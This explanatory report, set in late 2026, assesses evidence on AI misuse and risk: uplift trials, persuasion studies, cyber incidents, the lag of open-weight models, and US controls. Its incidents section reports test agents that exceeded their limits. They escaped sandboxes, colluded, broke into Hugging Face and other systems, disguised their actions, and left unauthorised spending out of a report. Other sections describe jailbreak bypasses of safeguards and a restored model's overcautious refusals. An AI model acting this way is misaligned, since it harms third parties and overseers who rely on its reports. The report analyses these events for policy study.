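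In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues measured uplift, which is the extra success a person has at a task with AI help compared with the same person without it. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, so the trial compared two similar groups. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet only. Participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus.

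Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's. The results are therefore compatible with AI nearly tripling the chance of completing the sequence or greatly reducing it.

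Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the individual tasks, where more people succeeded. They estimated that AI help made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the lower end, AI would have made people about a quarter less likely to succeed. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of five tasks, which is weak evidence of a modest benefit, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

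A larger trial could narrow the interval but would be hard to run. If 6.6% of people complete the sequence without AI and the true uplift is 1.4-fold, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each. Their trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect that would still matter for public safety.

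Later models may help users more, because they know more and make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice using them. Stricter safeguards could reduce that help. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so nobody has good direct evidence on the size of the change. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more because they can recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skills.

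In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. The trial supports their point about know-how, since about 94% of the novices failed even with a laboratory available to them, and an attacker would also have to get the equipment and materials. Even so, a low success rate is less reassuring for a pathogen that spreads than for most crimes, because one success could harm many people.

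### Persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This result is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest, because the study compared AI with highly skilled people and the donors gave up money. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply, as they did about the earlier experiment with a £20 bonus, that people often like giving to charity. Persuading someone to support a good cause is probably easier than persuading them to hand over their savings or help with a crime.

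A study also puts people in a conversation they might otherwise ignore. Outside a study, a fraudster or a political campaign first has to get their attention and some trust. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens once someone is talking to an AI system than of how many people it could reach.

An earlier study, published in *Science* in December 2025 and summarised by AISI at the time, tested how conversational AI persuades people on political questions, with nearly 77,000 participants. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A company that trains a model to persuade people could therefore unintentionally make it less truthful, even if no criminal ever uses the model.

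### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies use tests like these to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. It also covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

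OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and in September 2026 it placed the model there. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support this rating for both Astra models. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra failed against fully hardened targets seems to count against it. Much of the difference probably comes from what "hardened" means in each case. Zero Energy was well protected compared with an ordinary company network, but Irregular's hardest targets may have been much better protected. Because the Critical threshold depends on this word, OpenAI has a lot of room for judgement in applying it.

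Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones. This is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, because Opus 5.5 is a much later model and a company may act before it has proof of uplift. Since Anthropic's judgement may not rest on such proof, it can't replace a new trial.

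The developers write these thresholds, choose many of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. They know their models better than outsiders do, but they lose money if a high rating delays a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given their own models unwelcome ratings, which counts in their favour, but outsiders can't tell from this whether they would do so again when a rival was about to release something better. AISI offers a partial check, since it can run tests that the developers did not design.

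OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, relying on safeguards and limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts, so it might catch persistent attackers before they get through.

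Computer Weekly reported that by December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal bypass, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. That delay would deter a casual user, but a criminal group could easily spend several hours finding a bypass it could use until the provider noticed.

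## Incidents involving AI systems in use or under test

Ordinary software has already done far more damage than any known AI incident, so being a program is no guarantee of bounded harm.

### The worst failures of ordinary software

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The code, known as NotPetya, spread on its own between computers and made their files unreadable. Within hours it had reached companies around the world. The shipping line Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, told *Wired* that the US government put the total at more than $10 billion. Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that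 the exclusion did not apply.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

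Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, shows that a program can serve a strategic end. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. The worm infected roughly 100,000 computers but did little to most of them because it was designed to act only on particular industrial equipment, a restriction that the NotPetya malware lacked.

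### Attacks that people ordered

In September 2025, Anthropic detected spies using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. The spies broke into a few targets and stole private data. Anthropic spent ten days banning accounts and warning victims, which it could do because it hosted the model. It did not name the victims, so outsiders have been unable to check most of its account.

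Reports of criminal use became much more frequent in late 2026. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool that connects existing AI models to hacking software. The FBI said that hackers using ARTEX had stolen the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report on a *Washington Post* analysis. The tool's developer had removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but existing copies could not be recalled. India's national cybersecurity agency warned that AI-assisted attackers had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

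Other claims have weaker support:

- In September, Spain's data protection authority reported a breach in which an AI agent had allegedly altered personal records and reached invoices. The authority stressed that its information came only from the affected company, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026).
- A ransomware group called n0n says that it used AI agents to rob two credit card companies and a bank. The bank denies it and blames a software bug for its outage, National Law Review's *Ransomware Group n0n Claims it Hit Financial Industry with AI Agents* reports.
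- David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency (NSA), said on television that AI agents had stolen a client's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. Nobody has independently verified this, as Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) notes.

The security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average growth of 36% a year. It counted about 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, a pace that would bring the year's total to 10,000, or growth of about 41%. None of the incidents it analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian report on a *Financial Times* analysis. AI may be speeding up individual attacks, but in these figures the number of attacks is growing only slightly faster than before.

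Adevărul reports that US officials link the rush to install software fixes to recent outages at Microsoft, in American air traffic and on an internal NSA network. AI that finds flaws quickly can therefore contribute to failures like CrowdStrike's even when only defenders use it.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask a model to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.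 The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and reached private repositories and passwords. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with such tests. The agents also caused an outage in OpenAI's research systems and later gained full control of one of its research clusters.

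The damage was probably small because of what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and had collected passwords across four regions. An extortionist with the same access could have done much more damage. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

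Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent leaving messages and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was.

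Outsiders have checked this case better than most. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including CrowdStrike. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI testing organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not check the company's own account. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under study had disguised some of their actions, so even the raw transcripts need careful reading. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require outsiders to rerun the models, interview staff and search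 the training data.

At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests that had been left connected to the internet by mistake. SC Media reports that Claude Mythos 5 also published a malicious package in a public library of Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to the newsletter article *The Tireless Threat*. These accounts rest mainly on the developers' disclosures.

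The Australian case is better supported because the country's government confirmed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files in the country's Medicare statistics database and written files to an internal server. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on 10 September. Transluce, an independent laboratory that studies AI behaviour, had documented attempts by OpenAI's agents to extract data from another Australian health body and two American sites. *The Tireless Threat* also reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 user images to public websites. OpenAI cannot work out whose images they were, so it cannot warn the people affected.

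By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Later that month, Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (2026) described an agent that spent test cryptocurrency and left the spending out of its report. The amount was trivial, but the omission matters to anyone who relies on agents to report their own work.

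### Security failures or something new

On one reading, these are familiar security failures. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout compares them to a firewall that blocks one route while someone has overlooked another. California takes a similar position in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls AI models "complex software" and the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the law is the same for "a car or a toy". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

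California needs to show that OpenAI was at fault, so it has reason to stress how foreseeable the attack was. No court has tested its claims. Even if the state is right, a foreseeable harm can still be enormous. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term.

On the other reading, these incidents differ in kind because no person ordered the intrusions. OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) as of security. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. The Anthropic cases fit this reading less well, because testers had told the models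 they were in a simulation.

NotPetya also caused damage that no one had specifically ordered. Its creators did not single out Merck, and its code infected Russian companies too. The larger difference is that OpenAI's agents, unlike a worm, found new methods. After the outage in early July, OpenAI closed known routes and rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July agents had found other ways to communicate and reach the internet. A patch can stop every copy of a worm, but an agent may respond by looking for another flaw. This weakens the assumption that developers can repair harm as it appears.

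Better monitoring may compensate for some of this. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent again escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, much faster than in July, but that people did not stop the training run for another two hours.

### Comparison with nuclear weapons

When software causes harm, it is rarely clear right away how bad the harm will be or who caused it. By contrast, a nuclear explosion does its worst harm at once, and a missile's flight path usually shows who fired it.

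| Incident | Who intended the harm | When the public learned the source |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Russian military hackers | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; the United States did so after about eight months |
| Stuxnet | Reportedly the United States and Israel | Detailed press reports appeared about two years after its discovery |
| CrowdStrike update | Nobody | Within hours |
| Espionage with Claude Code | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | About two months after Anthropic detected it |
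| Hugging Face | Nobody | Five days after Hugging Face disclosed it |

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that applied only to releases would have come too late. Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, places the harm from AI at a later stage, when people misuse a released model.

Deterrence is also harder to apply to an intrusion that nobody ordered. Threats of retaliation work on governments, and penalties can make a developer more careful, but neither can influence a decision that nobody made. Australia, an American ally, received an explanation from OpenAI. If China had found an American company's AI agents in a health ministry's systems, it would have had good reason to suspect espionage.

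### How much a short record can show

California says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, of which it had made 27 public. The figure covers incidents of varying seriousness, not 80 successful attacks. Suppose, generously, that they were 80 independent trials with the same chance p of catastrophe. The chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)^80

If each incident independently had a 3.7% chance of becoming a catastrophe, or about 1 in 27, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in 80 incidents. A record of 80 incidents without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with a risk that high. At that rate, another 80 incidents would have about a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophe. The true risk may be far lower, but the absence of a disaster so far can't establish that. Newer models and new connections would also make future incidents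 different from past ones.

How the evidence was collected adds to the uncertainty. Developers ran several of these tests with weaker safeguards than their public products have, so agents in ordinary use may misbehave less often. But far more agents are in ordinary use than in tests, and many work where nobody keeps or reads a full transcript, so misbehavior may go unnoticed. Developers may also hide embarrassing incidents, and ransomware groups have an incentive to invent victims.

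## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

Nuclear inspectors can count uranium, and governments can refuse to supply it. Making a frontier AI model takes ideas, data, trained people, chips and electricity, and produces a set of weights. To slow the spread of AI, a government needs to control at least one of these that people cannot simply copy.

| Item | Can people copy it? | Can a government count and withhold it? |
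|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Yes | No, the core techniques are public |
| Data | Yes | Barely, since much of it comes from the open internet |
| Trained people | No, but their knowledge travels with them | Only by restricting jobs and travel |
| Weights | Yes, within hours | Only while every holder keeps them secret |
| Chips | No | Yes, with leaks through smuggling and rental |
| Electricity | No | It can measure a large site's use, but rivals generate their own |

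### Copyable and scarce inputs

Companies keep their latest training methods secret, but researchers take what they know to their next employer. Hosted models also leak data through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that guards its weights therefore still gives away some of what they contain whenever its model answers a question. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories progressed through distillation, which several of them deny. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and try to block distillers, though blocking them requires telling them apart from ordinary customers.

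Chips are the input to AI most like uranium, because access to them can be restricted. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby says that frontier training needs clusters of chips that are "massive, visible, and regulatable". One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A foreign company can get around an export ban by renting chips in a third country, but the US government recently tightened its rules on such rentals. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) has allegedly delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. If that is true, withholding chips can slow a capable laboratory, at least until it can switch to Chinese hardware, as DeepSeek is trying to do.

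Deciding how many chips are too many is much harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24, roughly an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but even a large error would leave a big difference. A threshold of 10^26 operations, one of the figures in China's draft export rules, would not have covered Kimi K2.5, because it is about 17 times the compute used to train that model.

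A developer can also add a dangerous ability without another huge training run. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the main run. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically on cyber tasks and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Post-training can still take a lot of compute, but a rule that applied only to new base models would not have covered GLM-5.3.

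### How researchers measure the lag

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They used the same index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when no existing model was clearly better. The lag was the number of days since that date, and it averaged four months.

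The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and used a generous test, counting an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's main score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports tests of two Chinese open-weight models on cyber skills. One part consisted of 70 short tasks, from some suited to a data analyst to others that usually need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

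The other part used simulated networks, including The Last Ones. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best cyber model at the time. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

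Newer figures differ even more. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on another general index, from Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index and put GLM-5.3 much further behind. Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 gives an even longer lag. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, a level of progress that Irregular first saw in a closed model with GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

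| Source | What was compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Pogorelec, October 2026 | Irregular's attack scenarios | GLM-5.3 | About 8 months |
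| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days at release |

Part of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between releases, so it is a better guide to how far behind open models usually are.

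The trend is unclear too. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than the lag in early 2026. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed since the first nine months of 2025, when newly released open models were 6 to 10 months behind. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies prevent distillation, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag at release is some evidence against this forecast.

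### Why dangerous use may come sooner or later

Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise Epoch AI's average gap from four months to nearly eight. But the correction may be too large, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

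A general score can also be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release on Raschka's measure, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. (CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. That would make sense if the stronger models refused to write attacks, because their answers would then contain no attacks to learn from. By contrast, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with a December 2025 model overall, but with a newer one, from February 2026, on cyber tasks.

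The lag behind the frontier may be the wrong measure for attackers, because most of them never had full use of frontier models. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. By late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported that GLM-5.3, too, could build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells safeguarded access and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so an independent repeat of this comparison would be useful.

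Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on a test built from flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. On this one skill, the open model GLM-5.3 had caught up within five months. Barry and Irregular both found longer lags for the same model on broader sets of tasks, but those lags don't matter to an attacker who only needs to exploit browsers.

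Criminals also need time to find hardware, set up the model and learn what it does well before they can use it dangerously. These delays are probably short for an organised group and long for a lone beginner, but none of the benchmarks measures them.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Price also affects how far a capability spreads, because being able to download a model is of little use to someone who cannot afford to run it. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on cyber tasks that both models always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, a 60% fall in four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold fall in five months.

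If those rates continued for a year, the price would fall about 15-fold in the first comparison and about 9,000-fold in the second. The larger figure mostly reflects a one-time saving from switching to a much cheaper supplier, so it is a poor guide to next year's prices. AISI used advertised prices, which can be above or below what it costs to run a model. It also ran the open models through other companies, whose charges may differ.

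Patel's forecast that prices will fall tenfold each year is at the low end of the estimates. In March 2025, Epoch researchers found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, with a median of 50. Prices from a single leading company fall more slowly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier. At that rate, the price would fall by a factor of a little over three in a year. Fable 5.2 is the better model, so the price of Fable 5.1's level of ability fell by more than 20%.

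These estimates disagree partly because some track the price of a token, a piece of text averaging somewhat less than a word, while others track the price of a finished task. A newer model may cost less per token but use many more tokens to reason through a problem. The estimates also differ in whether they compare one company's products over time or take the cheapest model on the market. For misuse, the lowest price of a finished task matters most, and some attacks are already cheap. Kumari reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computer time and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

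### Concentration at the frontier

Only a few companies still have the newest AI capabilities, while older ones become cheap. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, and TecAdmin lists all of them as available only as hosted services. On 3 December, the best closed model scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

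The largest training runs also need very large buildings. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. That would take almost five months on 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A government can find a site like that from its power connection alone, and it can regulate the handful of companies that own such sites within its borders.

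Frontier capabilities may therefore be controllable even when last year's are not. A rule on hosted frontier models could control who gets a new ability first, but it could not take back an ability once it has spread, which happens fairly soon. The rule would also have to cover both the United States and China to control the whole frontier. Mallaby wants the two governments to agree to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. In June, he estimated that China was about eight months behind and warned that it would soon release an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months later.

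### What a delay is worth

The short lag is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan prioritize resilience over nonproliferation. A Lawfare column goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". A lag of a few months can still be valuable, depending on how quickly defenders work.

Consider an illustrative example. Suppose that a restricted release gives defenders a new model L months before everyone else can use one like it, and that defenders halve the number of open weaknesses every h months. The share still open when wide access begins is

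2^(−L/h)

| Delay (L) | Time to halve the weaknesses (h) | Share still open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 79% |
| 7 months | 4 months | 30% |
| 7 months | 12 months | 67% |

Only the ratio of L to h matters, so doubling the delay has the same effect as doubling the defenders' speed. With slow defenders and a four-month delay, three more months of delay would reduce the share from 79% to 67%, while tripling the defenders' speed would reduce it to 50%. No delay helps if defenders do nothing, and even fast defenders start level with the attackers if there is no delay. Restriction and resilience therefore complement each other, although people often treat them as alternatives.

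The restricted release of Mythos Preview was a real case of this kind. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. But finding a vulnerability does not fix it, and nobody has published a reliable value of h for the software people actually run.

Repairs can even help attackers temporarily. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied fixes to the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws and build an attack that could steal files and passwords from anyone who opened a malicious page. Publishing fixes before users receive them may therefore create new openings for attackers, which the formula ignores.

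The formula also doesn't account for differences between defenders. Suppose half of all weaknesses are in organisations that halve their number every four months, and the other half are in organisations that never repair anything. After four months 75% remain open, and the share can never fall below 50%. Attackers can target the organisations that make no repairs, so a delay does the most good when someone uses it to help weaker defenders such as hospitals, schools and water companies.

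The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. In that time, even defenders who took a year to halve their remaining weaknesses would have cut them to about 6% of the original number. But nobody could repair a city's weakness to an atomic bomb. The end of the American monopoly also gave the weapon to just one more government, whereas releasing an open-weight model gives the capability to anyone who can pay to run it.

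## What happened when the United States applied weapons-type controls to AI

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the American government tried to restrict exports of model weights, foreign access to two hosted models, and the supply of chips to foreign data centres. It also used procurement law to exclude Anthropic from defence work. Congress had written the laws behind these measures for dual-use goods and untrustworthy suppliers, so officials had to fit AI into categories that did not suit it well.

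| Measure | What it restricts or restricted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exports of chips and of some closed models' weights | The government never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Supply-chain designation, March 2026 | Anthropic's products in defence work | One court struck down half of it; another upheld the other half |
| Fable and Mythos directive, June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two hosted models | The government lifted it after 18 days |
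| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, an executive order set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new frontier models. Anthropic gave officials a preview of its new model and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The Commerce Department sent its directive anyway, ten days after the order and three days after the model's release.

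The directive followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

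Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order removed an ability that anyone could still get that evening from other models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. But it also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. If they did, the department's decision to act against the whole product is harder to explain.

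On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. Some organisations therefore regained the version with fewer safeguards while the public still couldn't use the more heavily guarded Fable 5. This makes sense if the government trusted those users more than it trusted the safeguards. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

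Anthropic made several changes to get there:

- It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.
- It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and prompt warnings about serious bypasses.
- It offered staff and computing power for joint security research.
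- It began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would consider how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these measures. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

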